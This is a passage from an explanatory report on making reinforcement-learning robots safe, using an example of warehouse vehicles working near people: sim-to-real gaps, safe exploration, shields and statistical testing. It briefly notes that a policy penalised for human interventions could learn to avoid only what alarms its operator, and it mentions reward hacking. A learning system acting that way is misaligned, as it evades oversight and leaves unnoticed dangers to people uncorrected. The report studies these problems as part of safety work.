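Small differences between the simulator and the real vehicle matter because training tends to push a policy up to its limits. Suppose the simulated vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² and the real one at only 1.6 m/s². A policy that has learned to leave exactly 1.4 m when it approaches a stationary person at 2 m/s always stops in time in the simulator. The real vehicle needs 1.65 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.9 m/s.

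Training in many varied simulators helps with this. *SPiDR* (2025) also raises the cost wherever the simulators disagree about what happens next, which teaches the policy to avoid situations they predict poorly. Its policies met their constraints on two real robots with no further training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise moved policies straight from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone, and the drone flew between waypoints without collisions. However, its experiments did not meet some of the assumptions behind its theory.

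These results are encouraging about gaps between simulated and real physics, which engineers can measure and allow for, but gaps in how people behave are harder to bound. After a month of working beside vehicles that always stop, packers may start stepping out in front of them, and simulated packers will do this only if an engineer has thought to include it.

### Growing a safe region

If the company has one setting that it knows to be safe, it can work outward in small steps. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does this for flying robots with an algorithm called SafeOpt:

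1. Start with controller settings that engineers know to be safe.
2. Run an experiment and record how well it went.
3. Update a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction for every setting and a range of uncertainty around it.
4. Count a setting as safe only if the pessimistic end of its range is above the required threshold.
5. Among the safe settings, find those that might beat the current best and those that might allow more settings to count as safe.
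6. Try the most uncertain of these next, and return to step 2.

The guarantee rests on smoothness, the assumption that similar settings give similar results. A simplified version shows how. Say the company wants its vehicles to take a blind corner faster, and measures how much room they leave a dummy. At 0.8 m/s the gap is 0.5 m, and it must never fall below 0.2 m. If engineers are sure that the gap shrinks by at most 2 m for each extra 1 m/s, they can safely add

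(0.5 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.15 m/s

and try 0.95 m/s. If the gap there turns out to be 0.4 m, they can add another 0.1 m/s. But if a tall load starts to tip at 1 m/s, the next trial ends in an accident, and nothing in the earlier measurements would have warned them.

SafeOpt applies only where decisions do not change the state of the system, according to *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). It therefore suits tuning a vehicle's corner speed between runs, but not choosing wheel speeds ten times a second, because each choice determines where the vehicle is for the next one. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the idea to moving agents. The agent visits a state only if the model classifies it as safe and the agent can safely reach it and return.

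Sensors can replace some of this smoothness. Mitta and colleagues assume that the agent can see which nearby states are unsafe but does not know how reliably its actions work. The agent counts outcomes and estimates the risk over the next few steps, allowing for how little it has seen. Suppose a vehicle starts by treating stopping and sliding as equally likely, giving each the weight of one observation, and then brakes on a new floor 8 times without sliding. It estimates the chance of sliding as 1 in 10, but under the inequality that Mitta and colleagues use, it can be 90% confident only that the chance is below about 37%. After 998 stops without a slide, that bound falls to about 0.4%. The method is sensibly cautious early on, but an agent that starts with so little information would need an enormous number of trials to establish a rate as low as the company's.

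### Being able to get back

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by whether the agent can return. If someone recalls it at a random moment T, it must be able to get home with at least a chosen probability δ:

P(the agent gets home after a recall at time T) ≥ δ

The same way of returning must work in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose a fire door closes behind a vehicle and one of two other exits is open, but the vehicle has no information about which. A way back certainly exists, but going through the door was still unsafe. For similar reasons, planning with an average of the possible worlds is not enough.

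Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring 2 km by 1 km of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so a crater could trap it permanently. They measured success by how much uncertainty about the terrain fell.

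| Required chance of getting home | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring safety can therefore improve exploration where mistakes are permanent. A 100% safety requirement was impossible to meet, and a 98% requirement that used only the average terrain did as badly as having no requirement. The rover also had a good deal of prior knowledge from an orbital height map.

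In the warehouse, this criterion does not protect people from injury, since a vehicle that has just broken someone's foot can still drive home. Requiring the ability to return helps prevent vehicles from getting stuck in a lift or blocking an exit, but it must be combined with a separate limit on contact with people. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows such additions, for instance a limit on the chance of leaving a predefined safe set.

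### A person who steps in

A human supervisor can recognise dangers that nobody has written down. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (*Trial without Error*, 2017) had a person spend four hours overseeing an agent as it played Atari video games, stepping in before catastrophes. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions. When the catastrophes were simple, the method prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. The team concluded that it would not scale to harder environments because it would take too much human labour.

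A training run of 500 million decisions, as in the CRAX comparison, would take a real warehouse vehicle about 13,900 hours. One supervisor working 2,000 hours a year would need about seven years to watch it all.

Timing is the other weakness. If a supervisor takes a second to react, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 2 m in that time and another 1.4 m while stopping. The supervisor therefore has to start reacting when the vehicle is still 3.4 m from the person, long before it is clear whether the policy would have braked by itself. A supervisor who acts early enough to prevent a collision will also interrupt the vehicle many times when it would have braked in time.

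Robotics teams are trying to reduce the burden on human operators. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), existing systems generally rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in, and provide the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives the decision and the correction to an intervention agent that learns alongside the policy, and keeps the human as a backup. This may save labour, but someone now has to show that the intervention agent is reliable while it is still learning. The paper also describes an earlier method that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. A policy trained this way could learn to avoid whatever alarms the operator, which would include only the dangers the operator notices.

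### Asking before trying

DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) moves human judgement ahead of the first trial. Its program, ReQueST, uses a model of how the world moves to generate hypothetical behaviours, which a person then scores. It generates some behaviours with high predicted scores, some with low predicted scores, some whose predicted scores are uncertain, and some that are new. Those with high predicted scores can expose reward hacking, and those with low predicted scores provide examples of unsafe states. An agent acts on the learned reward only after the person is satisfied with it.

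In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and started its test in the opposite corner, near a trap. Agents that learned from their own experience rarely learned about the trap because they reached the goal first. The ReQueST agent never crashed in the test. However, DeepMind used simulated users and demonstrated the method only in simulated worlds with fairly simple dynamics.

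ReQueST teaches an agent which outcomes are bad, but it still needs a model of how actions lead to outcomes. DeepMind trained that model on random movements or safe demonstrations. Random movements are risky on a real floor, and safe demonstrations contain few near-collisions to learn from. In the warehouse, staff could easily mark an animation as bad if it showed a vehicle cutting between two people talking, but they could not judge from an animation whether a vehicle braking from 1.5 m away would stop in time on damp concrete.

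### Learning on a real car

Two 2026 studies from ETH Zurich combined several of these sources on hardware. Both used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind tyres. The cost function mainly measured the energy of the car's collisions with the tyres.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, started from a cautious policy trained in a simulator and kept it as a fallback. The new policy may act as long as

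cost so far + pessimistic cost of this action and of finishing with the old policy < budget

With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the new policy continues if the pessimistic estimate is 5, and the old policy takes over if it is 7. This is close to a shield, which checks every action in a similar way. The team repeated the experiment five times. By the end, the car earned roughly twice the old policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

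Vignola and colleagues used recorded driving instead of a simulator. They collected 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy and used them to train five neural networks to predict the car's motion. Each new policy had to meet the cost limit in all five networks' predictions. The car learned for 75 episodes, in three repetitions, and improved on the starting policy while staying within the limit. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs during training, which suggests that disagreement between the networks helped indicate danger.

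Both studies use a weak definition of "safe", because the limit applies to average total cost. Vignola and colleagues set their limit to allow minor contacts with the tyres, but the same contact might harm an ankle. Their mathematical guarantee covers a version with Gaussian processes, not the neural networks used on the car. A motion-capture system tracked the car, and the learning ran in episodes with resets between them. Three repetitions of 75 episodes give only 225 trials, too few to test a warehouse limit of one contact in 10 million missions. The studies do show that a real machine with a reasonable starting policy can improve by practice without large collisions, which most earlier work could not show.

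Caution during training can slow learning. In one of Wendl and colleagues' simulated tests, a fallback that simply braked also kept the agent within its limit, but the agent learned more slowly. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a safety layer used in robot air hockey, with the largest slowdown at the start of training.

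A cheaper option for the warehouse company is to have the vehicles practise at night in a locked hall, with dummies on rails and no people present. The requirement for the learning phase can then be "No person may be in the hall while a vehicle is learning", which a door sensor can check. Preventing harm to people then depends on a lock instead of a statistical model. The vehicles still can't learn how real packers behave this way, so the company would need recordings of normal shifts.

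### Frozen and continuing policies

Once a policy is in service, the company can keep it fixed or let it continue learning. For aircraft, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes a basic distinction between "learned AI", which has finished training and stays static in operation, and "learning AI", which continues to change while it operates.

For learned AI, the manufacturer shows that the system is safe before it enters service and then monitors it. It may record data in operation and train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance too. The FAA considers it impossible to do this for every version of a learning system. The safety argument would then have to cover the learning process itself, and the agency regards that as a subject for research. It suggests that such systems may need new rules, for example on active monitoring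 or recurrent certification. (The EU's machinery rules also single out self-evolving behaviour.)

Freezing the policy is the usual choice because test results and service records then apply to every vehicle. In the warehouse example, if each of the 50 vehicles learned separately and changed its policy once every working day, a year of 250 days would produce 12,500 policies with 16 hours of service each. Nobody could test them all, and one vehicle's record would be weak evidence about another's safety. With a frozen policy, the fleet gathers 50,000 hours a quarter on a single version, which is too little to confirm that the policy meets the tolerable rate but enough to study near misses.

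Freezing the policy does not keep the risk constant, because shelves move, brake pads wear, and people get used to the vehicles. The FAA expects manufacturers to consider the full range of conditions over the product's life and to treat departures from that range in service as a safety matter.

### Changes approved in advance

Assessing every version from scratch can make updates so slow that known faults stay in service. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) addresses this by letting the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission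 for each.

The method matters most for safety. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that, under the FDA's draft for devices in general, the method has to set out steps and pass criteria beforehand and make clear which parts apply to which change. A company that fixes its pass criteria before training can't relax them when a promising version narrowly fails.

A warehouse plan could allow retraining on new shelf layouts as long as the reward, sensors and top speed stay the same. Raising the top speed to 3 m/s would fall outside the plan and require a new assessment.

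Two problems need attention when the idea moves from diagnosis to control. A program that reads scans can take the same test set after every update, because its answers do not affect which scan comes next. A new driving policy gets into situations that the old one never met, so recorded missions cannot show what it would do, and the tests have to let it drive. The second problem is repeated attempts. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and engineers submit 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is

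1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or hold back some tests that the engineers have never seen.

### What to test again after retraining

Retraining can alter every number in a neural network, so training on a new aisle may change how the vehicle behaves in an old one and can erase caution that the policy had learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is why an ordinary RL agent failed in Saunders and colleagues' comparison. The company should assume that no behaviour has survived retraining until tests show that it has.

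It can still keep evidence that does not depend on the policy.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The policy, retrained in the same simulator | All tests of driving behaviour, including in aisles that the retraining did not involve |
| The simulator | The driving tests, and the comparison between simulated and real vehicles |
| The reward or a cost limit | The driving tests, and the search for reward hacking |
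| The brakes or the scanner | The hardware tests, the stopping distances, and then the driving tests |
| The conditions of use, such as a new cold store | The hazard analysis, and everything that follows from it |

After these tests, a cautious company would install the new version on one vehicle before the other 49 and keep the old version ready. This is a practical form of what Bragg and Habli called safe reconfiguration.

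### Whether to allow learning in service

The best argument for learning in service is that the real floor contains information no simulator has. Wendl and colleagues' car doubled its reward by practising on the real track. A vehicle that learns could also adapt to a changed floor within hours, while one updated quarterly would drive badly for weeks. And if the 50 vehicles learned separately, they would no longer all make the same mistake.

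The company can get most of that benefit without letting the vehicles learn in service. It can record data from the real floor, retrain the policy offline and test the result, though it mainly loses time by doing so. For rapid changes, it can give a frozen policy the relevant measurement. For example, a policy that receives the vehicle's measured braking as an input can slow the vehicle on a damp floor with no change to the network. If each vehicle learns separately, the vehicles are less likely to share the same mistake, but nobody knows which vehicle has which mistake.

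Responsibility is another difficulty. The FAA holds the designer, never the AI, responsible for whether a system meets its requirements, but a designer can hardly take responsibility for a newly learned policy that nobody has examined.

For machines that work near people, freezing the policy therefore seems right for now, except that the company could let a vehicle adjust a few settings within a range the company has tested in advance, such as a corner speed between 0.5 and 0.8 m/s. The safety argument would then already cover every policy that could result. This limited learning brings a smaller gain than free adaptation, but an assessor can check it.

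## Building a shield that blocks unsafe actions

A frozen policy can pass every test its engineers thought of and still choose a dangerous action in a situation they missed. A shield is meant to catch such actions. The policy proposes ten actions a second, and the shield checks each one against a safety requirement and replaces any that could make a violation unavoidable. Engineers don't need to understand the neural network to use a shield, because it depends only on the proposed action and the vehicle's situation.

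Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield for an RL agent automatically from the safety requirement, written in temporal logic, and a model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. The model can be coarse. It can also omit anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drop-off point or the reward, which often makes a shield easier to compute than a good policy.

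### A shield worked out by hand

In one example model, a vehicle drives straight toward a person who is standing still. The distance between them is a whole number of cells, and the vehicle's speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step, the vehicle can change its speed by at most 1 and then moves at the new speed. The distance must never reach 0.

The calculation runs backwards from contact:

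1. Mark every state at distance 0 or beyond as dangerous.
2. Mark any other state as dangerous if every action available there leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The first round adds only one state to the unsafe set, distance 1 at speed 2, because the vehicle can slow only to speed 1 and still covers the last cell. The second round adds nothing. At distance 2 and speed 2, for instance, the vehicle can slow to speed 1, reach distance 1, and then stop. The safe states are therefore those with a distance of at least 1 at speed 0 or 1, and at least 2 at speed 2. From a safe state, the shield allows every action that leads to a safe state and blocks all others.

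| Distance | Next speeds allowed from speed 0 | From speed 1 | From speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None: contact is unavoidable |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

At distance 3 and speed 1, accelerating would bring the vehicle to distance 1 at speed 2, too close to stop in time. The shield blocks the acceleration, even though contact would not occur until the following step. At distance 4, the same acceleration leads to distance 2 at speed 2, and the shield allows it.

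A faster vehicle, with a top speed of 3, shows why the calculation has to repeat. At distance 3 and speed 3, it can slow to speed 2 and reach distance 1 without touching anyone, so a one-step check would accept this state. The second round of the calculation marks it unsafe, because distance 1 at speed 2 is already dangerous. At speed 3, the vehicle needs a distance of at least 4.

People also move. A shield with an absolute guarantee treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game who may make any move the model permits. If the person may step one cell closer after each move of the vehicle, no state is safe, because a person can walk into a parked vehicle. The company therefore has to change the requirement to "no contact while the vehicle is moving". Speed 2 then needs a distance of at least 3, and the shield allows acceleration from speed 1 to speed 2 only from distance 6.

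Requirements about time work the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, and the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit follows from the valve rule and the flow model, so nobody had to write it into the requirement.

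The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the backward calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, and that current methods handle billions of states. A model of a warehouse can exceed that. A floor 20 m square has 40,000 cells of 10 cm. With 20 speeds and 36 headings, a model with one person has 28.8 million states, and adding a second person multiplies that by 40,000, to more than a trillion. Engineers therefore reduce the model to a few quantities, such as speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead.

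### Acting before or after the policy chooses

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. At distance 3 and speed 1 in the grid, a pre-shield would offer speeds 0 and 1, while a post-shield would intervene only if the policy proposed speed 2.

Several popular RL algorithms accept a list of forbidden actions, called an action mask, so a pre-shield is simple to add to them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that builds such masks. In one demonstration, two shielded agents learned to cross a slippery grid containing lava, one with a risk threshold of 1% and the other with 0.1%. Both earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. An unshielded agent also learned the task reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training.

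A post-shield suits a frozen policy because engineers can add it without changing the policy, but they have to decide what replaces a blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its options so that the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one. They also trained a simulated car to drive around a block. The car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas without one it was still crashing at the end of training. The shield took two seconds to compute.

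### When every action carries some risk

An absolute guarantee is impossible if the worst case can always happen. Suppose a braking command in the grid has no effect on one step in 100. The imaginary opponent could then make the brakes fail every time, so no moving state would be safe and the shield would keep the vehicle parked.

A probabilistic shield works with chances instead. For each action it finds the smallest chance of contact that remains if the vehicle behaves as cautiously as possible from then on, and it blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold. Accelerating at distance 4 and speed 1 leads to distance 2 at speed 2, where the vehicle must brake successfully twice in a row. The remaining chance of contact is

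1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

From distance 6 there is room for a failed attempt, and the chance is about 0.02%. A 1% threshold therefore blocks the acceleration at distance 4 and allows it at distance 6.

It is easy to mistake the threshold for a limit on the whole mission. With a threshold of 2%, the shield allows the acceleration at distance 4 every time. A vehicle that does this in front of ten people on one mission has a chance of contact of

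1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

even though no single action broke the limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this weakness but still prefers the rule, because shields that remember past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how much the weakness matters by comparing a common type of shield, which blocks an action if it adds too much risk, with new ones that track the history. The results below are for a simulated delivery drone that pursues its reward without regard for safety, under a 20% limit on the chance of a crash.

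| Shield | Chance of a crash | Share of the drone's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Absolute | 0% | 21% |
| Blocks actions that add too much risk | 24% | 100% |
| History-based, built from recorded flights | 20% | 66% |
| History-based, built during operation | 16% | 54% |

The common shield had no effect here. In other tests it blocked as much as the absolute shield, so its setting is hard to tune.

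Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of this kind can both guarantee the limit and avoid interfering with every acceptable policy. In a two-aisle version of the argument, a dispatcher sends the vehicle to aisle A or B with equal probability, and each aisle has a shortcut with a 2% chance of contact. The limit is 1% per mission. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the aisles meets the limit, but a policy that takes both shortcuts has a 2% chance of contact. When a vehicle in aisle A heads for the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in B. Blocking the shortcut may interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing shortcuts in both aisles lets the unacceptable policy through.

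*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by making the policy commit in advance to how it allocates risk. Each mission starts with a risk budget. With every action, the policy also assigns a budget to each situation that could follow, and the average of these must not exceed the current budget. In the two-aisle case, a policy could assign 2% to aisle A and nothing to B, or the reverse, and the shield would hold it to that choice. In the grid, a vehicle that starts with a budget of 2% and accelerates once at distance 4 has about 0.01% left if all goes well, so it can't repeat the manoeuvre in front of the next person.

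This better matches the company's requirement, which limits contacts per mission. But it needs a policy that can handle the extra choice, whereas a plain post-shield works with any policy.

### Changing the action as little as possible

In a physical system, distances, speeds and commands vary continuously, and a shield can correct a command slightly instead of rejecting it. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In every safe state, at least one available action must keep h from falling below zero.

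For the warehouse vehicle, let d be the clear distance and v the speed, with brakes that can manage 2 m/s². Leaving out the reaction time for simplicity, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/4

which is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. At each decision, the filter looks for the acceleration u closest to the policy's proposal that does not use up this margin too quickly:

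minimise over u: (u − u_policy)²
subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the margin may shrink. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. For a moving vehicle facing a stationary person, the rate of change of h is −v − vu/2, and the constraint becomes

u ≤ 2αh/v − 2

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the vehicle may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² when the person is 4 m away. At 2 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or harder, and at 1 m it must brake fully. If the policy proposes braking at 1.5 m/s² from 2 m away, the filter leaves the action unchanged, but if it proposes speeding up from there, the filter substitutes the gentlest braking that satisfies the constraint. While h is at least zero, the constraint never requires braking harder than 2 m/s², so working brakes can always satisfy it.

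The optimisation is quick, and the vehicle slows smoothly instead of driving at full speed until the last moment. Finding h is the difficult part. A vehicle that can only brake has an obvious h, but one that can also swerve, or that carries a swaying load, may not. Real filters also need a margin to cover the reaction time and the 0.1 seconds between decisions.

### Keeping an escape ready

A predictive filter needs no formula or table. At every decision, it searches for a short plan that starts as close as possible to the policy's action, satisfies the requirement throughout, and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. At distance 4 and speed 1 in the grid, the plan "speed 2, then 1, then 0" brings the vehicle to rest at distance 1, so the filter allows the acceleration. At distance 3, the same plan ends in contact, so the filter blocks it. Both results match the table.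 If the search fails at a later step, the vehicle can carry out the rest of the last successful plan.

The Simplex design is simpler still, because it uses one fixed escape. A trusted backup controller stands by, and a monitor decides who drives:

- The policy's action goes ahead if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards.
- Otherwise the backup takes over.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used this design to keep a simulated pendulum within 1 radian of upright. At each step, the monitor simulates the policy's proposed action, followed by up to five seconds of control by the backup controller. If the pendulum leaves the permitted range in the simulation, the backup takes over.

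For the warehouse vehicle, the backup could be full braking in a straight line. The main attraction of Simplex is that an assessor can check this backup by reading its code and testing the brakes, while the policy itself can remain opaque. Engineers use the same principle, called run-time assurance, for other controllers they can't fully trust. But a simple backup rules out some harmless actions. The vehicle might be able to steer around a pallet that it could not stop for, but a monitor designed around braking alone will prevent it from getting that close at speed.

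### What the guarantee takes for granted

All these designs come with proofs, but the proofs depend on assumptions that may not hold in a warehouse. The first is that the model is correct. In Alshiekh and colleagues' formulation, if the surroundings do something the model excludes, the game counts as won and the guarantee no longer applies. If the model assumes dry concrete and the floor is wet, a vehicle can hit someone even though the shield has no errors.

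Engineers can estimate the model's probabilities from data, but they have to account for the uncertainty in those estimates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the probabilities on simulated tasks, including a version of Pac-Man. Shields that used the best single estimate of each probability often missed the required safety level when samples were few, but shields that assumed the worst probabilities consistent with the data met it. Agents using these more cautious shields earned less reward until the samples accumulated, and with very few samples the team sometimes couldn't build such a shield.

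Sampling also gives only a coarse bound on rare harm. Even after 20,000 trials of an action without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 5,400, at 95% confidence. The company's tolerable rate is far lower, so its shield needs a model based on physical limits, such as the longest distance a braking vehicle can slide.

The shield must also know the true state. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield on a simulated robot that navigates among unknown obstacles with a laser scanner. Most of their shielded policies had no collisions, but one that had lost its own scanner input still collided in about 1% of runs. The team attributes these collisions to obstacles the scanner's beams missed and suggests adding beams. A known error is easier to handle. If the grid vehicle's scanner can overstate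 the distance by one cell, the shield should treat a reading of 4 as 3 and wait for a reading of 5 before allowing acceleration.

The shield must also finish each check before the agent has to act. The slowest shield that Heck and colleagues timed averaged about 700 checks a second, far more than the ten a warehouse vehicle needs, but safety depends on the slowest single check. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 0.2 m for each decision it misses. Kim and colleagues list the time needed to compute a safe alternative as an open problem for their method.

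One remedy is to run the shield less often. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the policy beforehand to find the situations in which it might violate the requirement, and turns the shield on only in those situations. But this ties the shield to one version of the policy, so the company would have to repeat the analysis after every retraining. A simpler precaution is to brake automatically whenever the shield's output is late.

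A shield enforces only the requirements it is given. A shield that only stops a vehicle from hitting what is ahead will still let it reverse into someone or park in front of a fire exit. Adding rules helps, but it may violate the last assumption, that a permitted action always exists (a property engineers call realisability).

Kim and colleagues show how easily a shield can end up forbidding every action. Their robot had to avoid collisions and, to keep it from going in circles, could not repeat an action in the same place within a set number of steps. If that number is large and the shield distinguishes only a few kinds of action, it can forbid all of them. With one combination of settings, the robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test runs. With another, this never happened in 500 runs, but a formal check proved that it could, a flaw that testing alone would have missed.

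The warehouse shield would likewise have no permitted action when avoiding people conflicts with keeping escape routes clear. The shield can make this less common by keeping the vehicle out of an escape route until there is room for it on the far side, but the company still has to rank avoiding contact first.

### Policies that come to rely on the shield

A policy in the grid might propose speed 2 whatever the distance to a person. If a shield substitutes the fastest permitted speed, the agent drives quickly and always stops in front of the person. The policy then earns full reward, so training does not push it to learn anything about people. Without the shield, the agent would hit the first person in its way.

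Hamilton and colleagues looked for this effect in a study of 880 agents. The tasks were balancing the pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They trained ten agents for each combination of settings and tested each final policy 100 times, both with and without the shield. These results are for one learning algorithm with a Simplex shield. In the rows marked "yes", the agent lost some reward each time the shield intervened.

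| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Whether agents became dependent on the shield varied with the task and the random numbers used in training. The penalty reduced dependence but did not prevent it. The most reliable method was to train without a shield and penalise violations directly. Training without a shield is unacceptable on a real warehouse floor, but it suits the warehouse company because its vehicles learn in a simulator.

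If the policy depends on the shield, the company has only one safeguard, even if the shield is always on. When the scanner gives wrong data about a forklift, the shield fails, and the policy has not learned to act safely without it. A safety case that credited the policy and the shield separately would count the same protection twice.

The company can detect whether the policy depends on the shield by testing the policy in simulation with the shield off, and by recording how often the shield intervenes in service. A high rate means that the shield is determining much of the system's behaviour. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the safety layer intervened on 81% of steps, so the good behaviour came mostly from the backup controller.

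### What a shield costs

Bragg and Habli worried that constraints might keep an agent from finding the best course of action, but they had no measurements. The measurements now available are mixed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated drone that delivers packages between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind pushes it off course. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps than with no shield. A shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone on a long detour around the buildings and lowered its final reward.

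A shield can also help by reducing the time the agent wastes on disasters. *Learning When to Act* reports that when the safety layer and its penalty were removed from training, a controller balancing a pole on a cart had to update its commands every 0.17 seconds on average instead of every 0.31. Such comparisons can mislead, however. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published studies of safe RL, they found that some had given the ordinary agents harder starting conditions or less tuning. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

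*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that safety and performance do not inherently conflict. It proves that a policy can learn behind a safety filter, with no knowledge of the filter, and eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. This counters the claim that shields always impair learning, but the result concerns long-run performance, and an overcautious filter will still limit how well the policy can perform. A policy that learns this way may also need its filter permanently.

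How well a shielded robot performs also depends on its policy. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a well-trained robot reached its target in 87% of runs with or without a collision shield, and the shield cut collisions from 3% of runs to zero. A robot that had lost its scanner input collided in 78% of runs without the shield. The shield stopped those collisions, but the robot reached its target in only 40% of runs, because it often moved back and forth until time ran out. Adding the rule against repetition and choosing the safe action nearest to the robot's own raised this to 69%. A shield can therefore prevent collisions but leave a robot with a poor policy often unable to finish its task, and stalled vehicles can create other hazards in a warehouse.

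In the warehouse, the shield's assumptions about how people move probably cause the most delay. If the shield allows for a person 2.5 m away walking toward the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, the vehicle must slow from 2 m/s to about 1.6 m/s to be able to stop in time. If it spends one minute of each 6-minute mission passing people at that distance, the mission takes 14 seconds longer, or about 4%. If the shield allows for someone running at 5 m/s, the vehicle must slow to about 0.5 m/s, and the mission takes nearly 50% longer. The company would struggle to argue that the 4% delay is grossly disproportionate to the injuries it prevents. To guard against runners, it would do better to put a barrier between the walkway and the vehicles' route.

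## Testing whether the requirement is met

The warehouse company now has a frozen policy and a shield, and must show that together they keep harmful contacts below one per million vehicle-hours. The obvious test is to run the vehicles and count harmful contacts. A safe fleet will have almost none, so the company needs to know how much evidence a count of zero provides that the rate is below the limit.

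### The rule of three

Suppose that every hour of operation carries the same small chance p of a contact, independently of all the other hours. The chance of n hours without a contact is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If some value of p makes a clean run very unlikely, and the run was clean anyway, the company can reject that value. Taking "very unlikely" to mean 5%, the borderline is at e^(−np) = 0.05. This gives np ≈ 3, or

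p ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in n trials, the data support an event rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can claim only that the death rate is below about 3%, not that it is zero.

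To support a claim that the contact rate is below one per million hours, the warehouse company needs 3 million hours without a contact. Its 50 vehicles run 200,000 hours a year in total, so the test would take 15 years. A single contact in that time would raise the hours needed to about 4.7 million, or 24 years.

Even a fleet that is safer than required could easily fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without a contact, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

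As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains, the 95% means that if the rate were above the limit, a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the fleet is safe, which would depend on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation also assumes that nothing relevant changes for 15 years. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a test supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. If the policy changes every quarter, each version runs for only 50,000 hours, and a clean record over that time supports only the claim that the rate is below 60 contacts per million hours, which is 60 times the tolerable rate.

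### Where testing runs out

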